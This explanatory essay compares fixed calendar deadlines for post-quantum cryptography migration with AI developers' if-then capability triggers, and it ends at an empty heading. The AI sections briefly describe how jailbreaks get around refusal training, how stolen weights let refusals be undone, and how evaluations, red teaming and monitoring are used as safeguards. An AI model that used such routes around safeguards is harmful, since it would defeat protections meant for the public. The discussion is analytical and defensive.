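# Fixed calendar deadlines and capability triggers for threats of unknown date

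## What are the two designs, and what is uncertain about the date?

Governments and companies sometimes have to prepare for a technological threat before it exists. With the Y2K problem, they knew the date. Software that stored years as two digits could misread 2000 as 1900, so programmers had until 1 January 2000 to repair it. By contrast, as the industry analyst Jon Brown points out in TechTarget's *Is post-quantum cryptography the next Y2K?*, nobody knows when a quantum computer will break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody knows when, or whether, an artificial intelligence (AI) system will be able to coach an amateur through building a biological weapon either.

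Governments have mostly responded to the quantum threat with *calendar mandates*, which are requirements or official targets to complete a protective action by a stated date, regardless of how far the threat has advanced. For example, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order, gives US federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to change how those systems sign data. Neither date depends on the progress of quantum computers. The term also covers softer targets, such as the "indicative" timelines to 2035 in *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

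AI developers have mostly chosen a *capability trigger*, a rule that requires a protective action once someone shows, or suspects, that a technology has reached a stated capability, called the *threshold* (or, by some writers, a "tripwire"). In AI, the rule is usually an *if-then commitment*: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and if they are not, the developer delays the model. For example, a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, says that if a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. The rule sets no date and requires nothing for a model that lacks the ability. The primer is an advocate's account, since its author helped develop the idea and has encouraged companies to adopt it, but it also discusses the difficulties.

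### What a quantum computer would break

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two computers that have never been in contact need a shared secret key, but others can listen on the only line between them. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving a computer a pair of linked keys, one to publish and one to keep private. In the simplest version, anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. The two computers use such a method to agree on a shared secret, a step called key establishment. They then encrypt the rest of the conversation with that secret, which is faster than using public-key cryptography throughout.

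Digital signatures use a pair of keys for a different purpose. The owner signs a file with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A laptop can use this to confirm that an update came from the software's maker and that nobody altered it on the way.

All of this depends on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who knows the two primes can work out the private key. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is quicker than working back from 3,233 to 61 and 53. For a number of some 600 digits, no ordinary computer could find the two primes in any useful time.

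A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. Shor's algorithm uses this property to find prime factors far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so longer keys are a poor defence: doubling the length makes an attack take only about eight times as long. The algorithm also solves the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA.

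A *cryptographically relevant quantum computer* (CRQC) is a quantum computer big and stable enough to break the public-key cryptography in common use. Its owner could calculate other people's private keys, read what they encrypt and sign in their names. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, Vought (2026) warned that a CRQC could be used to take control of or impersonate devices, systems and people. No CRQC is publicly known to exist yet.

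The remedy is *post-quantum cryptography* (PQC), which replaces the vulnerable arithmetic with mathematical problems that experts believe a quantum computer cannot solve efficiently either. Despite its name, it runs on ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first three federal PQC standards in August 2024, one for key establishment and two for signatures. Other kinds of encryption can largely stay. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes that its approved shared-key methods of adequate strength will remain secure. That reduces the work, but someone still has to find all the public-key cryptography in phones, payment cards, web servers and industrial sensors.

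Encrypted secrets are at risk before a CRQC exists, because an adversary can record traffic today and decrypt it once a CRQC becomes available, a tactic known as *harvest now, decrypt later*. Suppose a hospital sends a medical record in 2026 that should stay private for twenty years. If a CRQC arrives in 2036, anyone who recorded the transmission can read it while the record still has ten years left to stay private. Upgrading the hospital's encryption in 2030 would not prevent this, because the upgrade protects only what the hospital sends afterwards. Signatures don't carry the same early risk, since a forger needs a working CRQC at the time of the forgery.

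The extent of harvesting is hard to establish because an eavesdropper who only copies and stores traffic would leave little evidence. The White House order describes harvesting as a risk, and in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, called it "a real thing". Neither source gives a documented case.

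### What makes an AI capability dangerous, and how developers test for it

A dangerous AI capability is something a model can do that would let its users, or the model itself, cause large-scale harm. The Carnegie Endowment primer considers a language model that serves as a virtual expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people can make such weapons, partly because it takes expertise. A model that could answer a novice's questions and diagnose a failed step from a photograph would remove some of that obstacle for anyone with access to it. The primer treats this as a hypothesis about future models and proposes experiments partly to test it.

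Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users have found patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Theft is a separate problem, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can undo the refusal training, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Stolen weights are roughly comparable to harvested data, since a thief could take a model that looks harmless today and discover later, with better prompts or added tools, that it can do more than its developer measured.

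A quantum computer could prove its capability by factoring a single number of the size used in real keys. With AI, people have to design the proof. They use a *capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model has, or is near, a dangerous capability. Nobody could run the most convincing version. Researchers would give capable people with no relevant training basic equipment and the model, then ask them to make and release a real weapon, while a control group tried the same thing without the model. If the group with the model succeeded reasonably often and did better than the control group, the model would have the capability.

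Researchers can approximate this. They can set laboratory tasks that pose the same difficulties with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans, though this is still slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices over a chat channel. Researchers learn nothing about any existing model this way, but they learn where novices get stuck and what kind of help gets them past it, and they can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The cheapest approach, and the most common one when the primer appeared in 2024, is to ask the model biology and chemistry questions and compare its answers with people's.

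These question sets are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is therefore unlikely to be a useful weapons adviser, but a good score doesn't show that a model is one, because guiding someone through months of laboratory work takes much more than answering questions. As models improve, the cheap tests become less reassuring, and evaluators have to rely on the expensive ones.

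Any of these tests can also mislead. A model may fail because the testers prompted it poorly or withheld tools that a determined user would add, or it may pass because it memorised similar problems during training. Developers can allow for some of this error with a *buffer*, a margin that makes the trigger fire when evaluations suggest the model is close to the threshold, before it has clearly crossed it.

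### Three unknowns

It helps to split the uncertainty about timing into arrival time, response time and warning time, because the two designs depend on different ones.

*Arrival time* is when the threat becomes real. Estimates for the CRQC vary widely. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography* (November 2026 version) lists some as early as 2030, some 15 to 20 years away, and some more than 30 years away. Companies have lately leaned towards the early end. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reported warnings from Microsoft and others that a CRQC could appear within five years. Some of these firms build quantum computers or sell security products, so their forecasts should be treated with care, though they also know the hardware best. In NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, the NIST mathematician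 Andrew Regenscheid answers "We don't know" when asked how close such a machine is.

The threat may also arrive gradually. Phil Stupak, a former White House cyber official, told FedScoop that the first machine able to break encryption might work so slowly that the practical threat would come years later. Disagreement over the date is wider in AI, where some people expect the weapons-adviser capability imminently and others doubt it will ever emerge.

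*Response time* is how long it takes to put the protection in place once work begins. MeriTalk reports NIST's figure for past cryptographic transitions as 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full integration. At that pace, counting from August 2024, the present migration would end between 2034 and 2044, well after the earliest estimates for a CRQC. Much of the delay comes from steps that have to happen in order. Vendors build the standard into products, organisations buy them, and engineers fit them into systems that may be decades old. Some devices cannot support the new methods, so their owners have to replace them.

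Post-quantum standards already exist and the remaining work is to install them. For AI, however, the Carnegie Endowment primer in 2024 described reliable refusal of harmful requests as an open research problem, with no guarantee of when it would be solved. But an AI developer can hold back its own model until the protections are ready, whereas a federal agency cannot delay a foreign government's quantum computer.

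*Warning time* is the interval between a recognised warning sign and the arrival of the threat. A sign that nobody notices or believes gives no warning time. Companies publish a good deal about their quantum hardware, so outsiders can follow some of the progress, but a state could complete the final steps in secret. Brown notes in TechTarget that even a successful attack would not necessarily leave obvious evidence. With AI, the warning comes mainly from evaluations, so its length depends on how often and how well developers test, and how large a buffer they leave.

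A distant threat can still arrive with little notice. Suppose a defence takes eight years to build and the defender waits for a clear sign before starting. The defender will be ready for a threat that arrives in 2036 after ten years of clear signs, but not for one that arrives in 2045 after one year of them.

### Two ways to be wrong

A defender who does not know these quantities can act too late or too early. Dunkin told FedScoop that the US government's 2031 deadline is "too late. Way too late", and that the plan will probably leave most federal systems exposed when a CRQC arrives. In the same article, Stupak doubted that agencies could realistically move any faster. Both may be right, because the fastest timetable agencies can manage may still be too slow. The harm from acting late is also hard to undo, since an upgrade cannot make a decrypted secret confidential again and a developer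 cannot retrieve weapons advice that a model has already given.

Acting too early also does damage, though less dramatically. The NCSC guidance warns that the total cost of migration could be significant, and an organisation that spends money on a threat thirty years away has less to spend on the attacks it faces this year. Early movers can also commit to the wrong protection. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* gives the example of SIKE, a candidate for the new standards that two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke in 62 minutes in 2022, without a quantum computer. An organisation that had rushed to install it would have paid for a migration and ended up less secure. For an AI developer, acting too early means putting costly safeguards on a model that never needed them, or withholding a product from people who would have benefited from it.

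A calendar mandate lets work start without agreement that the threat is near, but it risks spending money earlier than necessary and can still be too late if the date is wrong. A capability trigger delays spending until there is evidence, and it fails if the evidence comes too late to respond. Which design handles an unknown arrival time better, and under what conditions?

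## How were the quantum migration dates set, and why did they move in 2026?

In May 2022 President Joe Biden gave US federal agencies their first overall date for replacing vulnerable cryptography. His National Security Memorandum 10 (NSM-10), *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing*, set the goal of mitigating "as much of the quantum risk as is feasible" by 2035.

The wording is loose enough that an agency still running vulnerable systems in 2036 could say that replacing them sooner wasn't feasible. Biden also made the work depend on Congress providing the money, and he gave nobody the right to enforce it in court. The requirements for preparation were firmer. Each civilian agency had to submit an inventory of its vulnerable systems within a year and update it annually. The National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, had to report every year on progress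 and on the funding needed.

Agencies could not have replaced much in 2022 anyway, because NIST had not yet published its main post-quantum standards. Until it did, Biden barred civilian agencies from buying commercial post-quantum products for operational use, though he encouraged them to test early versions. The ban looks wise in hindsight, since researchers broke SIKE a few months later. With the standards still pending, several later deadlines were counted from their release. NIST would then have 90 days to propose a timetable for retiring the old methods, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would have a year to tell agencies to write migration plans. None of the deadlines depended on the progress of quantum computers, although Biden left room for further directives as the machines and their risks matured.

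### Military and intelligence systems

The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a separate, stricter schedule for what the government calls national security systems. Stern (2026), speaking for NSA in the talk *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements*, explained that these include most of the systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run, including classified networks, weapon systems and GPS.

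In September 2022 NSA published the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), a list of the methods it would accept, with different dates for different kinds of product. *NSA announces new Post-Quantum resistant algorithm Suite 2.0 and Transition Timetable* (2022), a summary by the security vendor Entrust, gives some of these dates. NSA wanted software and firmware signing to start changing immediately, favour the new methods by 2025 and use only those methods by 2030. Web browsers, web servers and cloud services also had to favour the new methods by 2025 but had until 2033 to drop the old ones.

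Firmware is the software built into a device, such as the code that starts up a router. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) explains that firmware came first because many devices can't easily change the method they use to check a signature on their own firmware. A radio that leaves the factory with a vulnerable method may keep it for as long as the radio is in use. Every year of delay adds more equipment that the government will have to replace, no matter when the CRQC arrives.

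By December 2024 NSA also had a default timetable, from an update to the government-wide policy CNSSP 15. All new government purchases for these systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 from 1 January 2027. Agencies must phase out equipment and services that cannot support the new methods by the end of 2030, and must use the new methods by the end of 2031. All three rules apply "unless otherwise noted", and NSA may set separate dates for particular products. NSA kept 2035 as the formal goal but hoped to finish much of the work sooner. For browsers and cloud services, the new default date was two years earlier than the one in the 2022 list.

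The purchasing rule is probably the easiest of the three to apply, because nobody has to remove working equipment. It stops the stock of vulnerable equipment from growing, and ordinary replacement then shrinks it. But vendors need suitable products to sell. In March 2026, nine months before the rule was due to take effect, Stern was still asking them to commit to roadmaps so that NSA could comply with the rule.

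NSA's schedule is the most binding. A commercial product that lacks the approved methods cannot be used to protect a national security system unless NSA allows it in writing. The 2024 update also cancelled eight years of waivers from the earlier rules, and the officials who approve systems must report any deviation to NSA. The schedule still allows some delays. For example, a system already approved under one of NSA's product-testing programmes keeps that approval until it expires.

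Stern's slides also show why a final date matters more for signatures than for encryption. Two devices can have a quantum-resistant conversation as soon as both have the upgrade, so if 99% of devices have it, about 98% of conversations are safe (0.99 × 0.99). With signatures, however, if 1% of the devices on a large network still rely on the old credentials, an attacker with a CRQC can forge one and pose as its owner to every other device. The network is safe only once someone has cancelled the last old credential, and it helps if everybody knows in advance when that will happen.

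### When NIST will stop approving the old methods

NIST published its proposed timetable on 12 November 2024, 91 days after the first standards and one day later than Biden had allowed. The draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (IR 8547; Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), sets out two steps for retiring the old methods. NIST would first deprecate a method, meaning that an agency may keep using it if the agency accepts the risk. NIST would later disallow the method, meaning that agencies may no longer protect anything with it.

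NIST's draft proposed to deprecate only the weakest approved signature keys after 2030, a group that includes RSA keys of about 600 digits, and to disallow all approved keys after 2035. Longer keys would therefore have gone straight from fully approved to disallowed. NAESB, a standards board for the North American energy industry, reproduced the draft's table for signatures in a working document.

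That distinction makes sense against an ordinary computer, but longer keys do little to stop a quantum one. NSA tells users who ask that larger RSA keys would not deal with the threat.

NIST finalised the report on 27 October 2026 and dropped the draft's distinction between key sizes. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will now deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030 and still ban them after 2035. The years are the same as in the draft, but the final version is stricter because no key size keeps NIST's full approval from 2031 on.

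These rules apply directly to federal agencies. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) notes that they do not apply to every business, though they matter to technology providers and anyone who works with the government. A business that sells nothing to the government can ignore them, but it will probably get post-quantum cryptography anyway, because vendors rarely want to maintain separate products for the government and everyone else.

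### How Britain arrived at 2035

The NCSC published its timetable in March 2025 and explained its date more openly than any of the American bodies did. It chose 2035 by estimating how long organisations' work would take. It judged that ten years was enough for a full set of standards to appear, for companies to build products that use them, and for most organisations to adopt those products.

The earlier milestones follow from similar estimates. The NCSC expects a large organisation to need two to three years to find its vulnerable systems and write a first plan, so the target for that work is 2028. The most urgent migrations should then take another two to three years, so their target is 2031. The remaining four years are for everything else, including systems for which nobody yet sells a replacement.

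Some of the delay is outside any one organisation's control. When the NCSC wrote its guidance, it expected the final standards for using post-quantum methods in TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, in about 2027. The industry had also not agreed on how to fit post-quantum signatures into the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so an organisation that wanted to finish by 2028 would often have had nothing to install. Factories and power stations may also rely on sensors that engineers can't upgrade or can hardly reach.

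The calculation does not include an estimate of when a CRQC will arrive, and the NCSC seems to have left it out on purpose. Jeremy Bradley, who leads the team behind the timetable, said in an interview reported by Design & Reuse, a trade website for chip designers, that he expected the old public-key cryptography to "effectively become a legacy technology" in some years' time. The guidance similarly argues that as other organisations migrate, those that stay behind will be left with old systems and their risks. On this view, an organisation has a reason to move even if nobody ever builds a CRQC.

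A shared date also helps vendors and customers coordinate. Vendors don't want to build products until they expect customers, and customers can't plan until they know what vendors will sell. The NCSC suggests that organisations publish a statement of intent, with timelines, so that vendors can anticipate demand.

Nobody has to follow the timetable. Fame's *NCSC proposes its PQC transition timeline to UK Policy makers*, the page for a podcast with Bradley, describes the NCSC as an advisory body that shapes national direction but doesn't enforce policy. The NCSC wrote partly for regulators, who could turn its dates into requirements for banks or telephone companies. It also accepts that some organisations will miss the dates. It expects a "tail" of technologies to take longer than 2035, and lists tolerating the risk among the options for a system that is hard to migrate.

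The estimate of ten years may be optimistic. The NCSC presents it as a belief and cites no earlier migrations in support. NIST puts earlier migrations at 10 to 20 years, so the British date relies on this one going about as fast as the fastest of them, even though it is a larger job. The bigger weakness is that the time a migration takes is no guide to when an attack will become possible. If a CRQC arrives in 2032, an organisation that had followed the NCSC's advice perfectly would have protected its most critical systems, but the rest could be exposed for up to three years.

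### Do the American dates measure the same thing?

The 2035 goal also seems to be based mostly on how quickly agencies could migrate, though the evidence is less direct. Biden did not explain the year in NSM-10, but he told NIST to aim its timetable at moving as many systems as possible off the old methods "within a decade" of the first standards. His officials expected those standards by 2024, which would put the end of that decade in 2034, a year before the goal. The word "feasible" also supports this reading, because it refers to what agencies can manage.

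NSA is more explicit about its uncertainty, stating in its FAQ that it "does not know when there will be a CRQC" and that experts disagree significantly about the timing. It justifies acting now by the long life of military equipment and the secrets it protects. The sample schedule in Stern's slides starts with a commitment to buy only capable equipment and ends with switching off the old credentials in the fourth year or later. Four years after the January 2027 purchasing rule is 2031, when NSA makes the new methods compulsory. Stern does not draw that connection, so the match may be a coincidence.

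Rough forecasts of the threat were still the reason officials set a date at all. No government would pay for a migration if it thought a CRQC was a century away, and NSA says there has been "enough progress" in quantum computing that it must act. Officials seem to have chosen the particular date based on their estimate of the work.

Other countries' choices support this reading. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a survey by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, lists Australia's target for completing its transition as 2030 and Canada's dates as 2031 and 2035. Both countries rely on NIST's methods and face the same possible CRQC. The difference of up to five years more likely comes from what each government thinks its organisations can manage, or how much risk it will accept, than from different forecasts of when a CRQC will arrive.

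### The revision of 2026

In 2026 several organisations moved to earlier dates. Google and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, each chose 2029 as the target for migrating their own systems. These targets bind nobody else. They are also easier for the two companies to meet than they would be for a government department, because both write much of their own software and can update it without a public purchasing process.

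President Donald Trump signed the executive order on 22 June. The text on the White House website has no number, but *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the final version of NIST's report (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), cites it as Executive Order 14412. The deadlines of 2030 for key establishment and 2031 for signatures apply to *high value assets* and *high-impact systems*. High value assets are systems or data that the government has designated as especially important. High-impact systems are those for which it rates the possible harm from a security failure as "high". National security systems stay under NSA's rules.

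The White House order gives no reason for setting the deadline for key establishment a year before the one for signatures. The obvious explanation is harvesting, which threatens encrypted data but not signatures.

Trump gave OMB 90 days to turn the order into instructions for agencies. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them two days later as memorandum M-26-15, so his staff must have written most of it beforehand. He added a third group to the priority list, made up of any other systems that hold highly sensitive data or that an agency considers especially vulnerable to a CRQC. Agencies should include systems whose data they expect to still be sensitive in 2030, and systems that use public-key cryptography to control who can log in. The group could cover a large share of government computing, but each agency decides what belongs on the list.

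The memorandum divides the work into five phases:

| Phase | Period | What agencies should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | Find vulnerable systems, assess the risks, name responsible officials and develop further plans |
| 2 | 2027–2028 | Run pilots and migrate some priority systems early |
| 3 | 2028–2030 | Finish moving priority systems to post-quantum key establishment |
| 4 | 2031 | Finish moving priority systems to post-quantum signatures |
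| 5 | By 2035 | Migrate the remaining systems, taking account of risk and of what vendors offer |

The 2035 goal therefore still applies to everything outside the priority list, and the last phase is about as flexible as NSM-10 was. An agency can cite low risk or the lack of a suitable product as a reason to migrate a system late.

Vought also asked every agency for a migration plan within 120 days, by 22 October. He told agencies to align their plans with NIST's report, but NIST didn't publish the final version until 27 October, when it withdrew its full approval of longer keys after 2030. Agencies that met the deadline had to work from the 2024 draft. This may not have mattered much, since Vought expected the plans to change over time. Biden had wanted OMB to request such plans within a year of the first standards, by August 2025, but M-26-15 came ten months after that. Agencies then had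 four and a half years to meet the first migration deadline.

Several parts of Trump's order also aim to speed up the migration itself. NIST must speed up the programme that tests cryptographic products, because many agencies cannot use a product until it passes. Agencies must look for ways to buy tools jointly, and NIST must complete a trial migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027. Vought also requires *cryptographic agility*, which means building systems so that engineers can swap one method for another without replacing everything around it. This would help again if someone broke one of the new methods. If these measures work, they will shorten the response time and make an earlier date more realistic.

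The order may also affect private companies. Trump gave the officials who write the federal purchasing rules 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose requiring certain contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The requirement would become binding only if those officials adopted a final rule. Those contractors would then have an earlier deadline than most of the government's own ordinary systems.

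For the agencies themselves, the deadlines are instructions from the president. As with NSM-10, they depend on funding from Congress, and nobody can sue over a missed date. A 2022 act of Congress requires OMB to make agencies plan their migration, but the 2030 and 2031 deadlines come from the executive order, and a later president could change them with another order.

### What prompted the change?

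The documents give reasons for hurrying but do not explain why the priority date moved to 2030. In the order, Trump cites the danger of large quantum computers in the hands of adversaries, the risk of harvesting, and the wish to keep the country's technological lead. None of this was new in 2026. Biden had described the danger from a CRQC in 2022, and NIST had called harvesting a "pressing threat" in its 2024 draft.

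Vought's reason is the closest to a forecast. He wrote that "steady advancements" in quantum computing may produce a CRQC "in the coming decade". A decade from June 2026 ends in 2036, so his sentence would support a 2035 deadline nearly as well as a 2030 one. The word "steady" also doesn't suggest that a particular breakthrough had alarmed anyone. Biden had asked agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by 2035. Vought's objective repeats this almost word for word but moves the date to the end of 2030, and he doesn't explain what had made the work easier.

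Research had been lowering estimates of how many qubits an attack would need, and Google and Cloudflare had brought their own targets forward. This may well have influenced the White House's decision to move the dates, but neither the order nor the memorandum cites any study or company.

A simpler possible explanation for the choice of years is that both were already in use. By December 2024, NSA had adopted the last days of 2030 and 2031 as its deadlines, and NIST's November 2024 draft had its first cut-off after 2030. Trump's order applies the same two days to the most important civilian systems but divides the work between them differently. New research may have persuaded officials to hurry, and they may then have borrowed existing government dates. This is an inference, since the order does not mention NSA's timetable.

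The new deadlines no longer reflect how long such a migration normally takes. The end of 2030 is a little over six years after the first standards were published, much less time than NIST reports for earlier transitions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because NIST's figure is for full integration, while the 2030 deadline covers only key establishment on priority systems. Still, The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) quotes NIST's warning that the deadlines "leave little margin". NIST also stresses that the years from 2030 to 2035 are for lower-risk systems with old technology, not an extension for the important ones.

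Agencies must give priority under the memorandum to data that will still be sensitive in 2030, which suggests that officials were also considering when a CRQC might arrive. Data that loses its value before a CRQC exists would be safe, so the requirement makes sense if one could exist by about 2030. Vought does not say that he expects one so soon, but he seems to treat 2030 as the year the danger could begin.

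As of March 2026, NSA and the NCSC had both kept their dates. *Transitioning National Security Systems to a Post Quantum Future* (Stern, 2025), a talk from January 2025, gave the same NSA dates in softer language. It said NSA "expected" new purchases to be capable of quantum resistance, while the March 2026 wording was that they "must be" quantum-resistant. The June order did not change these dates and only asked NSA's director for a yearly progress report.

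The NCSC had not yet revised its guidance, which set 2035 as the date for completing the migration. It had less reason to do so than that date suggests, because it had already asked organisations to finish their highest-priority work by 2031. The American order put civilian agencies on a similar schedule, with the most important systems done by 2030 or 2031 and the rest by 2035. Those agencies must follow the order, whereas British organisations can still treat the NCSC's dates as advice.

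## How does an if-then commitment for AI work?

An if-then commitment has no date, so its timing depends on how people word the threshold, how they test for it and what they promise to do when a model reaches it. Holden Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment explains these parts with one example, a model that could advise a novice on building a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky did not copy the example from any company's policy, to leave out the commercial and legal concerns that shape those policies. He has since joined Anthropic, one of the developers whose policies he discussed.

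### Choosing a threshold

Karnofsky defines his threshold in terms of a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. He offers these figures only as examples. He leaves the meaning of "catastrophic" open, but gives the trillions of dollars lost to Covid-19 as one point of reference.

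Small changes in a trigger's wording can change when it is met. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, assumed a user with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology. A model can probably help that user succeed before it can help someone who knows less, so OpenAI's version should be met a little earlier.

Later that year, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed criteria for deciding which capabilities need a threshold. The capability should plausibly emerge fairly soon, developers should be able to design a test for it, and it should be able to cause tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The protections against it should also be hard to put in place. If a quick and easy measure would work, he argues, developers should adopt it as soon as the danger seems even somewhat plausible. A trigger is only useful for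 protections that are too burdensome to adopt early.

He also leaves out dangers that society could contain after the first incidents. A model that made fraud easier might do some harm, but banks would respond with better fraud detection before the losses became enormous. Six candidates remain:

- advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging weapons of that kind
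- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research itself

### Testing, and leaving a margin

Nobody can directly test whether a model would help a real attacker make a weapon. Developers instead use easy-to-run question sets, which can rule out this capability in a weak model but not in a strong one. Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within about a year. In one, the model would guide an amateur through an entire safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still be of little use to a real attacker, but the developer would have no better test left. He argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has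 the capability, and act accordingly.

In early 2024, developers were still some way from having tests like these. In its report on the Claude 3 models, which the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes, Anthropic said that a strict pass mark for weapons-related tests was difficult to define. The company set a low one instead. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have discussed the result with experts, who would have decided whether the risk was real. In one trial, people using Claude 3 without its safeguards answered harmful biology questions faster and slightly more accurately than people with only internet search. Anthropic considered the improvement in accuracy minor and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

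A model can also become dangerous between two tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, therefore set a buffer in *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the methods. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed for a sixfold gap between the level that triggered a warning and the level it considered dangerous.

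Suppose the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm is set at 100. A model tested at 99 units does not set off the alarm. The next test, at 396 units, does, while the model is still about a third short of the danger. If the alarm were still at 100 but the danger began at 300, the model would have passed the danger point before the second test.

The arithmetic works only if someone can predict how capability grows with effective compute. In its running record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer and could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques. In October 2024 it replaced the figure with a general requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect a model's capabilities.

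### The protections and the promise to delay

In Karnofsky's example, a model that reaches the threshold needs two protections. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting weapons advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Neither protection is enough alone, because a thief can undo the model's refusal training and a customer can get around it with a jailbreak.

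To meet the first requirement, a developer can train the model to refuse, have other AI systems watch for harmful requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Removal is difficult because developers may not find all the relevant training data, and deleting it could make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 combined checks on who gets access, automatic filters on questions and answers, later review of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. Developers can test such defences by *red teaming*, in which a dedicated team tries to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, and the defences are good enough only if the team fails.

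Security for the weights is harder to define because one weak point can undermine the rest. Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on guidelines from the research organisation RAND, which set out the security needed against different kinds of attacker. A developer that releases its weights publicly cannot meet the requirement. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding such releases above the threshold, but he leaves the question open because open models also have large benefits.

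If a developer cannot provide both protections, it should not offer the model or even keep a copy. In practice, it probably has to pause training once tests suggest the threshold is near, since a finished model is already worth stealing. The pause gives the developer time to build the missing protections.

### Why leave out the date?

Karnofsky's main argument about timing is that people can accept the same commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who expects an AI weapons adviser next year can support the commitment because it should bring strong protections soon, while someone who expects one in thirty years, or never, can support it because it should require little more than testing in the meantime. Both still have to agree that the capability would be dangerous and that the protections would be worth their downsides.

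Protections take time to build, however, so a developer that starts only when the trigger fires may face a long delay. Karnofsky therefore suggests planning backwards from a forecast. If a company expects to reach the threshold in three years and needs two years to build its defences, it should start within a year. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Karnofsky also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build better protections because they cannot sell powerful models without them.

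An if-then commitment lets companies agree on a rule even if they disagree about when a capability will arrive, but that disagreement matters again when each company plans backwards from the date it expects. A company that expects the capability in ten years will start building its defences much later than one that expects it in two. If the capability arrives early, the first company will have only its promise to delay to fall back on.

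### Enforcement and the escape clause

Delay puts a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. Karnofsky accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause, which lets a developer stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has drafted one with several conditions. The developer must have strong reason to think others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models and must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It would then ask the US government for advice, tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, and push for limits on every developer, including itself.

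The clause makes the commitment easier to sign, but when competition is closest, it weakens the promise to delay. Each developer also judges for itself whether the conditions apply.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough in the long run. He outlined a path from company policies to industry standards and outside audits, and then to regulation, perhaps as early as 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI planned to share important decisions with their boards and to bring in outside auditors.

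In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he concedes several other limits. Testers will probably never be able to completely rule out a dangerous capability in a model. It is also hard to know whether a particular risk outweighs the benefits of the technology. Commitments suit a small number of large catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Developers may also prepare for the wrong danger, though he thinks some of that work would still be useful because strong security for model weights helps against many threats.

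His most serious concession is that the early commitments, which he describes as experiments, may not be good enough if extremely dangerous capabilities appear within a few years. So even though if-then commitments don't require a forecast of when a threat will arrive, they could still fail if it arrives before anyone has learned to use them.

### Who decides, and how often do they test?

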